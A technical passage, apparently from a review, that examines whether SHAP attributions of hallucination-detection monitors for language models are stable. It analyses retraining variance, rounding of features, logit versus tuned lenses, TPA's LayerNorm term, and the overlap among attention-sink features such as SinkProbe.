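Another experiment used DistilBERT, a small language model. The researchers scored each word in ten sentences by the average attention it received, then made ten versions of the model by adding random noise to its attention weights. In 88% of pairs of neighbouring words, the flip rate (how often the order of the two scores differed between versions) exceeded 10%. When they instead fine-tuned the model on movie-review sentiment with five different seeds, 14.5% of pairs exceeded that rate.

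The fine-tuning result is more realistic than the one from adding noise to the weights, because nobody trains a model that way. But it's a coarse measurement. Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so if one model disagrees with the other four, the flip rate is already 40%, which is the rate reported for the words "not" and "bad". The paper calls the evidence preliminary and doesn't claim that its theorem covers attention weights.

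This experiment retrains DistilBERT itself, whereas researchers normally retrain only the monitor and keep its target model fixed. The result suggests that a second training run of the target model could change the attention statistics, and retraining only the monitor would not reveal that change.

### Averaging over retrained monitors

The remedy in *The Attribution Impossibility* is to give up completeness. The researcher trains about 25 monitors, computes each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in every one and averages the results. For each pair of features, let $\bar d$ be the average difference in importance over the 25 monitors and $s$ its standard deviation between them. The test statistic is

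$$Z = \frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt{25}}$$

If $Z$ is below 1.96, the report lists the pair as tied. Suppose attention entropy beats a norm feature by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then $Z$ is 1.0, and the two are tied. With an average difference of 0.06, $Z$ is 3.0, and attention entropy ranks higher. Even then, if the differences are roughly normal, about 27% of individual monitors would reverse the order.

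In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate within groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. But 25 models weren't enough for perimeter and area in the Breast Cancer data, where the flip rate was still 30%. By the paper's formula, that pair needs about 120. The paper reports that the rate fell to zero at 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so they apparently had no second set of 50 to compare with the first.

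A tie therefore means that this many retrainings couldn't separate the features. It doesn't show that they matter equally, and a larger set of monitors might separate them.

Averaging over seeds also leaves most of the variation that comes from the data. Caraker and colleagues crossed seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds and found that, for one tuned model, the data and the seeds contributed about equally to the variation in importance. DASH cut the part due to the seeds by 86% but the part due to the data by only 31%. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) likewise finds that importance measures computed over a whole Rashomon set can be unstable when the data change. It is better to give each of the 25 monitors a fresh resample of the responses as well as a new seed. For a logistic regression, resampling is the only way to get 25 different monitors.

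*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) raises a more basic objection: many different ensembles may fit the data equally well, so ensembling may only replace the question of which model to use with the question of which ensemble to use. The paper reports the range of a feature's importance over all good models instead of an average. The range shows whether good monitors need the feature, not how much they use it on average. If the lowest value is well above zero, every good monitor of that type needs the feature. If two features are near-copies, the lowest value for each will be close to zero, because a good monitor can use the other.

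### What the average describes

The average attributions describe the monitors as a group. When the deployed monitor flags a response, its own attributions explain the score, while an average over 25 other monitors may credit features that the deployed one barely uses.

The average also adds no new information about the target model, because all 25 monitors use the same features, computed by the same formulas, and learn from the same kind of labels. If a feature ranks high because it cancels noise in another feature, or because of a quirk in how the dataset was built, it can rank high in all 25, making the ranking stable but misleading.

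Caraker and colleagues give a small example in which the ranking is stable but some of the credit is wrong. They generated an outcome that depended on only one feature, then added a second feature that had no effect of its own but had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. One tuned model gave the second feature 6.8% of the credit, and DASH gave it 8.9%. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%. All the methods ranked the two features in the right order every time, so the stability score was perfect even though the second feature received credit. Training more monitors would estimate that share more precisely but would not bring it to zero.

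### The control for comparing target models

Researchers often train one monitor per target model and treat differences between the SHAP plots as differences between the language models, as Lu and colleagues did when LN_NUM changed direction between two sizes of Llama2. To justify that inference, researchers need to know how much the plots would differ between two monitors trained on the same target model.

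*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) uses a method that could also be used to test monitors. It trains each type of classifier on 47 features with 20 different seeds, then compares the SHAP rankings from all 190 pairs of runs. Over the full ranking, the linear model was the most consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, against 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. The results were different for the top five features, where the study measures overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Boosted trees scored 0.80 and random forests 0.76, but a neural network scored 0.38, which corresponds to two lists sharing two or three of their five features.

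Two neural-network monitors could therefore have quite different top-five lists even if their target models were identical. Correlations over the full ranking can hide this. In the freight data, rankings from different types of classifier correlated at 0.83 to 0.98, largely because most of the 47 features were unimportant in all of them. Those rankings were also averaged over seeds, and averaged rankings tend to agree more closely than rankings from single runs. A fair test compares rankings from single runs.

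A researcher could train 20 monitors for each of two target models, using a different resample of the responses and a different seed for each monitor. That gives 190 pairs of monitors to compare within each target model and 400 between them. If the top-five lists overlap about as much between target models as within them, retraining noise is enough to explain the published difference. If they overlap much less between target models, retraining noise can't explain it, but the cause may still be that the two sets of responses differ in topic, length or type of error.

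A researcher can use the same monitors to test whether a feature's association with hallucination reverses between models. For LN_NUM, the researcher would count how many of the 20 monitors trained on Llama2-7B associate high values with hallucination, then do the same for those trained on Llama2-13B. If all 20 did for Llama2-7B and none did for Llama2-13B, the difference would be worth explaining, but counts of 12 and 9 could easily result from retraining alone.

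## How much of the result comes from the way the features were built?

Even a ranking that stays the same after retraining depends on how the researcher computed each feature from the model's internal signals. This involves many small choices, such as whether to average over the whole network or over each third separately, and whether to keep a number's sign. Experiments on ordinary tabular data show that an even simpler choice can make a big difference.

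### Rounding a single column

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained an XGBoost classifier on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. For one person, age received the largest attribution of any feature. They then divided the range of ages into 12 equal intervals and replaced each age with the median age in its interval. When they explained the same classifier again, age dropped to fifth place.

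Rounding can make an unusual value look ordinary. If few people in the data are 30, an age of 30 differs from most background rows, but "under 50" may match most of them.

In a separate experiment, the researchers retrained the classifier each time they changed the age intervals. Age then moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people, and where it had ranked first, it often fell by three to five. Coarser intervals generally made age less important. Part of this change is accurate, because retraining on coarser ages produces a different classifier with less information about age to use. Some of it may also be ordinary variation from retraining. In a second dataset, about public health insurance, merging White and Black respondents into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. Someone could exploit this sensitivity to hide a feature's importance.

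*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) added a control for the explainer's randomness. Patel trained a random forest on another census dataset, froze it, and explained 120 predictions with KernelSHAP and LIME. Patel then rounded each age to the midpoint of its interval and explained the same predictions again. To measure noise, Patel reran both explainers on the original ages with different random seeds. The table gives the typical change in the attribution to age after rounding, divided by the typical change from rerunning the explainer.

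| Intervals for age | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59.43 | 3.23 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.06 | 0.59 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.43 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17.02 | 1.15 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.89 | 0.99 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.38 | 0.10 |

Rounding changed the SHAP attribution by more than the noise in all six conditions, but the LIME attribution in only two. Rounding may still have affected LIME in the other four. Patel measured the noise using different random draws but used the same draws before and after rounding, so effects smaller than the noise can still be visible.

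Rounding the ages hardly changed the classifier's behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.914 with the original ages and at least 0.909 with rounded ones, and at most 5.8% of the 120 predictions switched class. Yet between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the intervals, kept the same predicted class while their SHAP attribution for age changed by an amount larger than 95% of the noise measurements. A stable AUROC is therefore poor evidence that a change in the features did not affect the explanations.

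The rankings changed much less than the attributions. The top three features typically stayed the same, and the median rank correlation was at least 0.979. The number of columns is one likely reason for the contrast with the 20-place shifts. Patel kept each categorical feature, such as occupation, as a single column, which gave 12 columns to rank. Hwang, Bell and colleagues gave every category its own column, so age could shift by more places.

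Patel also proves that rounding ages before they reach a frozen classifier gives the same KernelSHAP attributions as explaining the original classifier for a person with a rounded age, against background rows with rounded ages. The attributions with and without rounding are both correct, but they describe different inputs. Similarly, a monitor's attribution to "attention entropy" applies only to the particular summary of attention entropy used. Another summary can get a different attribution even if the monitor performs equally well.

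### Latent Debate: fifteen statistics about True and False

The monitor that Chen, Yin and Toni (2025), in *Latent Debate*, propose involves many more choices than rounding an age. Its target models read a claim, such as "The city of Zhangzhou is in China", followed by the words "The statement is True or False:", and then answer. A hallucination here is an answer that conflicts with established facts. The features come from a graph that the researchers build in five steps:

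1. They take the hidden states of the last five or six tokens of the prompt at every layer except the final one. Six tokens and the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B give 186 hidden states, each of which they call a latent argument.
2. They apply the logit lens to each hidden state, keep only the probabilities of "True" and "False", and rescale the result to run from −1 (False) to 1 (True).
3. They multiply this number by a weight for the token, which measures how much the meaning of the text changes without that token. A separate language model supplies the weights. The product is the argument's initial strength.
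4. They connect the arguments in each layer from left to right, then connect the last token's arguments from the lowest layer to the highest. Two connected arguments with the same sign support each other. If the signs differ, one attacks the other.
5. They update the strengths along these connections. If $\tau$ is an argument's initial strength and $E$ is the sum of the final strengths of the arguments that feed into it, its final strength is

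$$f = \tanh(E) + \tau\,(1 - \tanh|E|)$$

For example, an argument that starts at −0.5 and receives an attack of strength 0.1 ends at −0.35, so it still leans towards False, but less strongly.

The sign of the last argument in the graph predicts the target model's answer. On average across six datasets, it matched the model's actual answer for 83.6% of claims with Llama-3.1-8B, 92.4% with Mistral-7B and 96.6% with Llama-2-13B.

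This agreement is weak evidence that anything like a debate takes place in the target model. A single logit-lens reading, taken at the last token just below the final layer, matched 87.0%, 97.2% and 95.4% of the answers for the three models and did better than the whole graph for two of them. Chen, Yin and Toni reply that a single reading ignores the model's internal structure. But they designed the graph's connections themselves. When they compared four ways of connecting the arguments, average agreement ranged from 47.8% to 84.3%, and they use the one that scored highest.

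To build the monitor, the researchers divided the layers into a lower, a middle and an upper region and computed five statistics in each: the number of attacks, the mean and variance of the initial strengths, and the mean and variance of the final strengths. They trained an XGBoost classifier with 100 shallow trees on these 15 features. Its average AUROC was 0.82, the same as that of SAPLMA, a probe on raw hidden states. When they trained both on one dataset and tested them on the other five, the classifier on graph features averaged 0.75 and SAPLMA averaged 0.69.

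They then ran interventional SHAP on the monitor. The variance of the initial strengths had the largest mean absolute attribution, especially in the middle region. They take variance as a measure of disagreement and conclude that disagreements in the middle layers "play an important role in detecting hallucinations". Elsewhere they describe the analysis as a way to study why the target model hallucinates.

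### Does the variance measure disagreement?

One of the five statistics, the number of attacks, counts disagreements directly, so its AUROC is a simple check of how informative that count is by itself. It averaged only 0.58, compared with 0.77 for the variance of the initial strengths. On TriviaQA, the two scores were 0.65 and 0.91.

The low score for attacks doesn't settle the question, because the count is crude. A clash between strengths of 0.01 and −0.01 counts as much as one between 0.9 and −0.9, and the count leaves out pairs of arguments that have no connection in the graph. Variance takes the size of the strengths into account and covers every argument in a region, so it could be the better measure of disagreement. The trouble is that it also responds to other things. For strengths $x$,

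$$\text{Var}(x) = E[x^2] - (E[x])^2$$

so variance depends on how large the strengths are as well as on whether their signs differ. Three invented sets of four arguments show the effect:

| Strengths | Mean | Mean square | Variance | Neighbours with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 3 |
| 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3 |

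The arguments in the first row all lean towards True and those in the second row split evenly, but the two rows have the same variance. The third row has as many clashes as the second but one-sixteenth of the variance.

If all the strengths had the same size $a$, variance would measure only disagreement. It would equal $a^2$ minus the square of the mean, so the monitor could get the same information from the column for average strength. SHAP's division of credit between the two columns would then be little help in telling which one mattered. In the published results, average initial strength had an AUROC of 0.74 on its own, not far below the 0.77 for variance.

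The token weights add another source of variance. Suppose every hidden state gives the same reading $c$, so there is no disagreement at all. The initial strengths still differ, because each is $c$ times its token's weight $w$, and their variance is

$$c^2\,\text{Var}(w)$$

With weights of 0.1 and 0.5, the variance of the weighted readings is 0.0064 when both readings are 0.4 and 0.0256 when both are 0.8. The second variance is four times as large, even though the readings agree just as completely and are more confident. Since the weights come from a separate language model, some of the variance doesn't come from the target model.

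The SHAP chart plots mean absolute attributions, so it also doesn't show whether high or low variance pushes the monitor towards "hallucination". Chen, Yin and Toni illustrate their interpretation with one correct and one hallucinated answer. The hallucinated answer does show more conflict, but a coloured summary plot would show whether that pattern holds across the data.

The average strength raises a similar problem. The researchers say that in the top layers it reflects the target model's confidence in its answer. But the average is signed, and the model is as confident at −0.9 as at 0.9. If the model simply made more mistakes when it was unsure, the mistakes would cluster around zero, with correct answers on both sides, and the average's AUROC would be about 0.5. A value of 0.74 suggests that mistakes were more common towards one end of the scale. That could happen if, for example, the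 model called too many false claims true.

The test would be fairer with two more features. One is the share of arguments on the minority side, which measures disagreement regardless of the arguments' strength. The other is the average absolute strength, which measures confidence regardless of sign. If variance still ranked first in a monitor with both features, confidence and one-sidedness would be less likely explanations, but this would not fully establish that variance reflects disagreement.

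### A lens that predicts better and detects worse

All of these statistics start from the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that, in GPT-Neo-2.7B, this lens systematically favoured some words over others until the very end of the network. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

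$$p^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_\ell x^{\ell} + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts the correction to bring the prediction at layer $\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Chen, Yin and Toni rebuilt their features with this lens and compared the results on three datasets. In the table, agreement is the percentage of claims on which the graph predicted the target model's answer, and AUROC is multiplied by 100.

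| Dataset | Agreement, logit lens | Agreement, tuned lens | AUROC, logit lens | AUROC, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Claim | 92.4 | 99.8 | 83.7 | 59.2 |
| CounterFact | 78.2 | 96.4 | 82.5 | 57.3 |
| Company | 89.2 | 83.4 | 93.4 | 84.5 |
| Average | 86.6 | 93.2 | 86.5 | 67.0 |

On average, the tuned lens made the graph better at predicting the target model's answers but much worse at detecting its mistakes. The researchers suggest that training each middle layer to match the final layer "may distort middle-layer information relevant to factuality signals". This is plausible, because that training rewards matching the final answer whether or not it is true. If the model is about to call a false claim true, the tuned lens learns to read "True" from the middle layers, even if those layers also contain evidence for "False".

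The logit lens misreads middle layers, and its errors may happen to vary with something that helps detection, such as the topic of the claim. A high AUROC alone therefore doesn't show that the target model's middle layers contain conflicting information about the claim. Even if they do, "disagreement in the middle layers" describes the hidden states as decoded by the logit lens.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. The paper lists Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the target model for this comparison, but its logit-lens results match those reported elsewhere for Llama-3.1-8B. If the two lenses were applied to different models, some of the gap could come from differences between those models.

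The choice of lens mattered less in two other studies. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained random forests to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. Their features included the entropy of the lens's prediction at each layer and the rank of the word the model produced. For Llama-3-8B, the forests' accuracy was 78.2% with the logit lens and 77.9% with the tuned lens, and the gap was just as small for two Llama-2 models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open language models can help explain closed ones, compared the two lenses on 100 prompts in a test it describes as exploratory and found no sign of a significant effect.

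Matching the final output was also the wrong goal in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), as it was in *Latent Debate*. The paper used both lenses to choose the layer of Gemma-2-2B at which adding a vector to the hidden state would change the output most. The layer chosen with the logit lens was the best or nearly as good for four of five types of task, compared with one for the tuned lens. On analogies, the layer chosen with the tuned lens was three layers off and achieved 8% of the best possible effect. Because results differ by task and by feature, researchers who draw conclusions from lens-based features need to check whether those conclusions hold with a different lens.

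### What TPA's LayerNorm term measures

The choice of lens also determines whether one of TPA's features exists. TPA divides each token's probability among seven sources. One of them, the final LayerNorm, produces LN_NUM, the feature whose direction reversed between Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B. The results below follow from the equations that Lu and colleagues published but do not appear in their paper, and the numbers are invented for illustration.

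The usual logit lens normalises a hidden state before it applies the output matrix. *Eliciting Latent Predictions* defines it this way, and so does *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025), which extends the method to newer models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) likewise normalises any hidden state that hasn't yet passed through a normalisation layer. TPA's lens leaves this step out. For a hidden state $h$ and a token $y$, it reads

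$$\Phi(h, y) = \text{softmax}(W_U h)_y$$

TPA defines the LayerNorm term as the token's final probability minus this reading after the last layer, $L$. The target model does normalise before it produces its final probabilities, so

$$\Delta P_{\text{LN}} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h^{L})\big)_y - \text{softmax}\big(W_U h^{L}\big)_y$$

Both parts of this formula use the same vector, one with normalisation and one without. The LayerNorm term is the difference between the two results.

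If TPA used a lens with normalisation, the two readings would be identical and the term would be zero for every token. The sources would still add up to the same final probability, so the amount now assigned to that term would move to the embedding, attention and feed-forward terms. The table starts from the earlier one-layer example, and its second column assumes readings of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.30 with normalisation.

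| Source | TPA's lens | Lens with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial embedding | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Attention | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Final LayerNorm | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both columns are valid ways to divide the total. But a monitor built on the second column would have only zeros in LN_NUM, so SHAP couldn't rank LN_NUM, and there would be no reversal to explain.

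The formula also suggests how a reversal could occur without any difference in what LayerNorm does for the two models. Llama models use a version of LayerNorm that divides a vector by the typical size of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. If those factors were all equal, normalisation would simply multiply the scores of all tokens by one number. Imagine a vocabulary of two tokens, and compare a model in which that number is 2 with one in which it is 20:

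| Final probability of the chosen token | LayerNorm term, scores × 2 | LayerNorm term, scores × 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

A larger LayerNorm term goes with lower confidence in the first model and higher confidence in the second. If both models make more mistakes on numbers they are unsure about, high values of LN_NUM would point towards hallucination in the first model and away from it in the second, as in the SHAP plots for the two Llama2 models. Real models have unequal factors and much larger vocabularies, so this is only a possible explanation. A researcher could investigate it by comparing the size of the final hidden states in the two Llama2 models and plotting LN_NUM against the average probability of numerals.

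TPA's LayerNorm term comes from reading one vector in two ways, so testing whether a language model needs LayerNorm takes a different experiment, one that changes the model. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the LayerNorm layers from GPT-2 models. The loss of GPT-2 XL, the largest, rose by only 0.03, and they conclude that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. Their result may not carry over to Llama.

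### Confidence spread over seven columns

TPA's seven sources always add up to the token's final probability, and averaging within a part of speech preserves that sum. For example, the seven contributions for the nouns in a response add up to the average probability that the target model gave those nouns. The 126 features therefore contain the model's average confidence for each of the 18 parts of speech, but no single column holds it. If the monitor uses this confidence, SHAP has to attribute its effect to the seven sources.

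This can make a source look important when only confidence has changed. Suppose the nouns in one response have an average probability of 0.90, of which the retrieved text contributes 0.36. In another response the target model is half as confident, and every source contributes half as much:

| | Confident response | Unsure response |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of nouns | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Contribution of retrieved text (RAG_NOUN) | 0.36 | 0.18 |
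| Retrieved text's share of the total | 40% | 40% |

The retrieved text accounts for the same share in both responses, but RAG_NOUN is lower in the second. If low-confidence responses contain more hallucinations, a summary plot could show low RAG_NOUN pushing the monitor towards "hallucination". Lu and colleagues found this pattern and took it as a sign that the target model was neglecting the retrieved text, but a general loss of confidence could produce the same plot.

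Measuring contributions in probabilities also affects each source's share of the total. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and the chosen token's score starts 4 points below the other's. Attention narrows the gap by 2 points, and the feed-forward network then closes the remaining 2. The chosen token's probability goes from 0.02 to 0.12 and then to 0.50, so attention gets credit for 0.10 and the feed-forward network for 0.38, although each changed the gap by the same amount. The component that acts second gets more credit here because the same change in score has a larger effect on a probability near 0.5 than on one near zero.

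Lu and colleagues know that their features contain the token's probability and present this as an advantage, since low probability is a known warning sign. This is an advantage for detection. The model's confidence probably doesn't explain all of TPA's performance, though. For Llama3-8B, TPA had an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.62 for a baseline labelled perplexity, which normally measures how improbable a text is to the model. But a single score for the whole response is weaker than 18 separate averages in a trained classifier.

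A better comparison would be to train the same XGBoost ensemble on those 18 averages alone and see how much of TPA's performance remains. The researcher could then put confidence in separate columns and replace each source's contribution with its share of the total, leaving out tokens with probabilities so close to zero that the shares become unstable. If low values for the retrieved text's share of nouns still made the new monitor more likely to predict "hallucination", a general loss of confidence would be a much less likely explanation.

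## Can differently named features measure the same thing?

Several research groups have built monitors from attention weights, each with its own features and explanation of why they work. But features computed from the same head's table of attention weights can overlap even when their formulas look unrelated. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz introduce a monitor called SinkProbe and argue that four earlier kinds of feature all depend on attention sinks.

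### Attention sinks and SinkProbe

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention although it carries little meaning. It is usually the first token, often a marker for the start of the text. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted an attention head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this test on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. They trace sinks partly to the rule that attention weights must add up to one, so a head's attention has to go somewhere. When they trained models of up to a billion parameters without this rule, no sinks developed. Since sinks are normal, only differences in their strength could signal a mistake.

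The sink score measures that strength. If $A_{u,i}$ is the attention that token $u$ pays to token $i$ in a text of $T$ tokens, then

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} A_{u,i}$$

This is the average attention that token $i$ receives from itself and all later tokens. The SinkProbe paper has $T-i$ in the denominator, which would be zero for the last token, so the formula here follows Gu and colleagues.

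SinkProbe computes this score for every token in every head, sorts the scores within each head and keeps the $k$ largest. A logistic regression then uses these scores from all heads as its features, 6,720 in total for Llama-3.2-3B when $k$ is 10. Sorting discards which token each score came from.

The researchers tested SinkProbe on four target models and seven datasets, two of which contain mathematics problems. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it disagreed with the reference answer. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 model-dataset combinations, usually by a small margin. The table shows the results on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions.

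| Feature | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention (from LLM-Check) | 0.723 | 0.801 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.736 | 0.820 | 0.787 | 0.765 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.743 | 0.816 | 0.776 | 0.782 |
| Topological divergence | 0.754 | 0.818 | 0.772 | 0.776 |
| Sink scores | 0.758 | 0.821 | 0.789 | 0.787 |

The AUROCs in the last four rows are within about 0.02 of each other for every model. The researchers report sink scores and Laplacian eigenvalues at the best of up to nine values of $k$, which gives those two a slight advantage over features with no $k$ to choose. Similar AUROCs don't show that the features carry the same information, because two monitors can be equally accurate and catch different mistakes. The features' formulas are better evidence of whether they measure the same thing.

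### Five features from one attention matrix

Consider one head and three tokens, where the first token is the prompt and the other two are the response. Each row shows how one token divides its attention:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0\\ 0.7 & 0.2 & 0.1\end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0.3 & 0.3 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The first token is a strong sink in $A$ and a weaker one in $B$. All five features change:

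| Feature | Calculation | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink score, first token | Average of the first column | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Laplacian eigenvalue, first token | Sink score minus self-attention | −0.17 | −0.40 |
| LLM-Check's Attention Score | Average logarithm of the diagonal | −1.30 | −0.54 |
| Lookback ratio, last row | Average attention to the prompt, divided by the sum of the averages for prompt and response | 0.82 | 0.46 |
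| Topological divergence | Total length of the shortest links from the response to the prompt | 0.50 | 1.20 |

The Laplacian eigenvalues have the closest relation to sink scores. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat the tokens as a network linked by attention. The Laplacian is a matrix that can help reveal bottlenecks in a network. Theirs subtracts the attention matrix from a diagonal matrix that holds the average attention each token receives. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the result is triangular, and the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries:

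$$\lambda_i = s_i - A_{i,i}$$

This identity is exact for every token in every head, but the two monitors can still use different tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its self-attention is always 1 and its eigenvalue is never above zero. In $A$, it has the largest sink score and the smallest eigenvalue. Both monitors keep only the largest values in each head, so the Laplacian monitor may leave out the strongest sink.

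The Attention Score is more loosely related to attention sinks. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues define it in *LLM-Check* (2024) as the average logarithm of each token's attention to itself. A token's attention to itself and to earlier tokens sums to one, so a strong sink leaves less for the token itself, but so does attention spread evenly over many earlier tokens.

The two papers also disagree about the direction of the effect. The SinkProbe paper says Sriramanan and colleagues observed lower scores for hallucinated text. But in their worked example, the tokens of a documentary's title average higher in the hallucinated version (−5.42) than in the truthful one (−5.85), and they say the pattern holds more generally. More self-attention leaves less attention for a sink, so this result doesn't fit a simple rule that hallucinations come with stronger sinks. The example uses errors that another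 model inserted into a finished text, which may partly explain the difference.

Topological divergence comes from TOHA, a method designed for answers based on a supplied text (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025, *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*). The distance between two tokens is one minus the attention between them. The divergence is the total length of the shortest set of links that connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. In $A$, these links have lengths of 0.2 and 0.3.

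If every response token gives more than half of its attention to a sink in the prompt, the shortest links all lead to that sink. The divergence per response token then equals one minus the average attention that response tokens give to the sink, so a stronger sink means a lower divergence. Yet Bazarova and colleagues found that hallucinated responses had higher divergence in certain heads and gave more attention to the first token.

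Both findings can be true if those heads copy text. A copying head might put 0.9 of its attention on a matching word in the prompt, which makes a link of length 0.1. If there is no match, it might put 0.6 on the first token, which makes a link of length 0.4. Bazarova and colleagues found that many of these heads were among the target model's strongest copiers, but that attention to the first token was a poor substitute for the full feature. On the CoQA dataset with Mistral-7B, a classifier that used attention to the first token had an AUROC of 0.61, against 0.98 for one that used topological divergence.

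The lookback ratio has the loosest connection, and the SinkProbe paper says that no algebraic formula links it to sink scores. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the average attention to the context tokens, divided by the sum of that average and the average attention to newly generated tokens. Suppose the context is a start marker and one word from a document, and two generated tokens follow it. The last token's attention to these four tokens, in order, changes from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). The sink score of the start marker falls, and the last token's shortest link to the prompt grows from 0.3 to 0.6. The lookback ratio stays at 0.8 because it doesn't distinguish attention to the document from attention to the start marker.

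The same name can also refer to opposite quantities. The SinkProbe paper puts attention to the response in the numerator, which gives one minus the ratio that Chuang and colleagues defined. A logistic regression works equally well with either version. The coefficient and the feature's distance from its mean both change sign, so the SHAP values stay the same. In a summary plot, the dots would keep their positions but swap colours, because high feature values become low ones. Two plots could therefore seem to contradict each other when the results agree.

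### Different explanations for related numbers

Chuang and colleagues hypothesized that a model is more likely to contradict a document if it attends to its own output instead of the document. Their monitor, trained on question answering, detected such hallucinations well, with an AUROC of 0.91 on new questions and 0.85 on summaries. *LEMON* (2026) still describes the lookback ratio in terms of this hypothesis.

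But in the SinkProbe experiments, the lookback ratio also detected wrong answers on TriviaQA, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.87. Its general-knowledge questions come without a document, so too little attention to a document can't explain the result. The hypothesis might still explain it if broadened to include too little attention to the question.

Chuang and colleagues also used their monitor to choose between candidate continuations while the model was writing, which raised the share of accurate summaries on the XSum dataset from 49.0% to 58.6%. The monitor can therefore be used to pick out better text. Because the method selects among finished candidates without changing the model's attention, the improvement doesn't show that attention to the document made the text better.

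Binkowski and colleagues proposed that the Laplacian eigenvalues reflect a bottleneck that disturbs the flow of information through the model. When they compared hallucinated and correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the eigenvalues differed significantly in 91% of heads, and the self-attention feature did in 80%. This is good evidence of an association, but anything that changes the attention pattern could produce it, with or without a bottleneck. In the SinkProbe paper, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz later described the same eigenvalues as sink scores with self-attention subtracted.

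Work on models that take images and text offers another explanation. *SAGE* (2026) proposes that sinks take attention away from the image, so the model relies more on which words usually come next. According to *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026), earlier work widely assumes that weakening sinks reduces hallucinations in these models.

SHAP can't choose between these explanations, and the Laplacian identity shows why. Suppose one monitor multiplies a token's Laplacian eigenvalue by 10. A second monitor has separate columns for the token's sink score and self-attention, with coefficients of +10 and −10. The two monitors give every response the same score. Now take a response in which the sink score is 0.5 against an average of 0.4, and self-attention is 0.1 against an average of 0.2:

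| Monitor | Laplacian eigenvalue | Sink score | Self-attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One column | +2.0 | – | – | +2.0 |
| Two columns | – | +1.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |

A reader might take the first result as a sign of disrupted information flow and the second as a sign of attention sinks. Both results correctly describe the same calculation, and they differ only because of how the researcher arranged the columns. When the features are less closely related, the division of credit among them also depends on how SHAP and the monitor handle correlation.

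### Does SinkProbe's own explanation escape the problem?

The SinkProbe researchers propose that when a model hallucinates, it shifts from spreading attention over the input to "compressed, prior-dominated computation", in which it relies on what it learned in training. This explanation goes beyond what sink scores measure, so they looked for support in the value vectors, which hold the information that attention copies from each token.

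A head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. A token with 0.9 of the attention and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a token with 0.1 of the attention and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. A strong sink can therefore have little direct effect on the output, and Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens.

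SinkProbe compares the length of the attention output in hallucinated and correct answers, at tokens that were important to the monitor. The paper shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on two datasets. In both, the difference peaked in the middle layers, where the monitor's coefficients were also largest, although some layers did not follow the pattern. The paper concludes that the monitor relies more on sinks with large value vectors.

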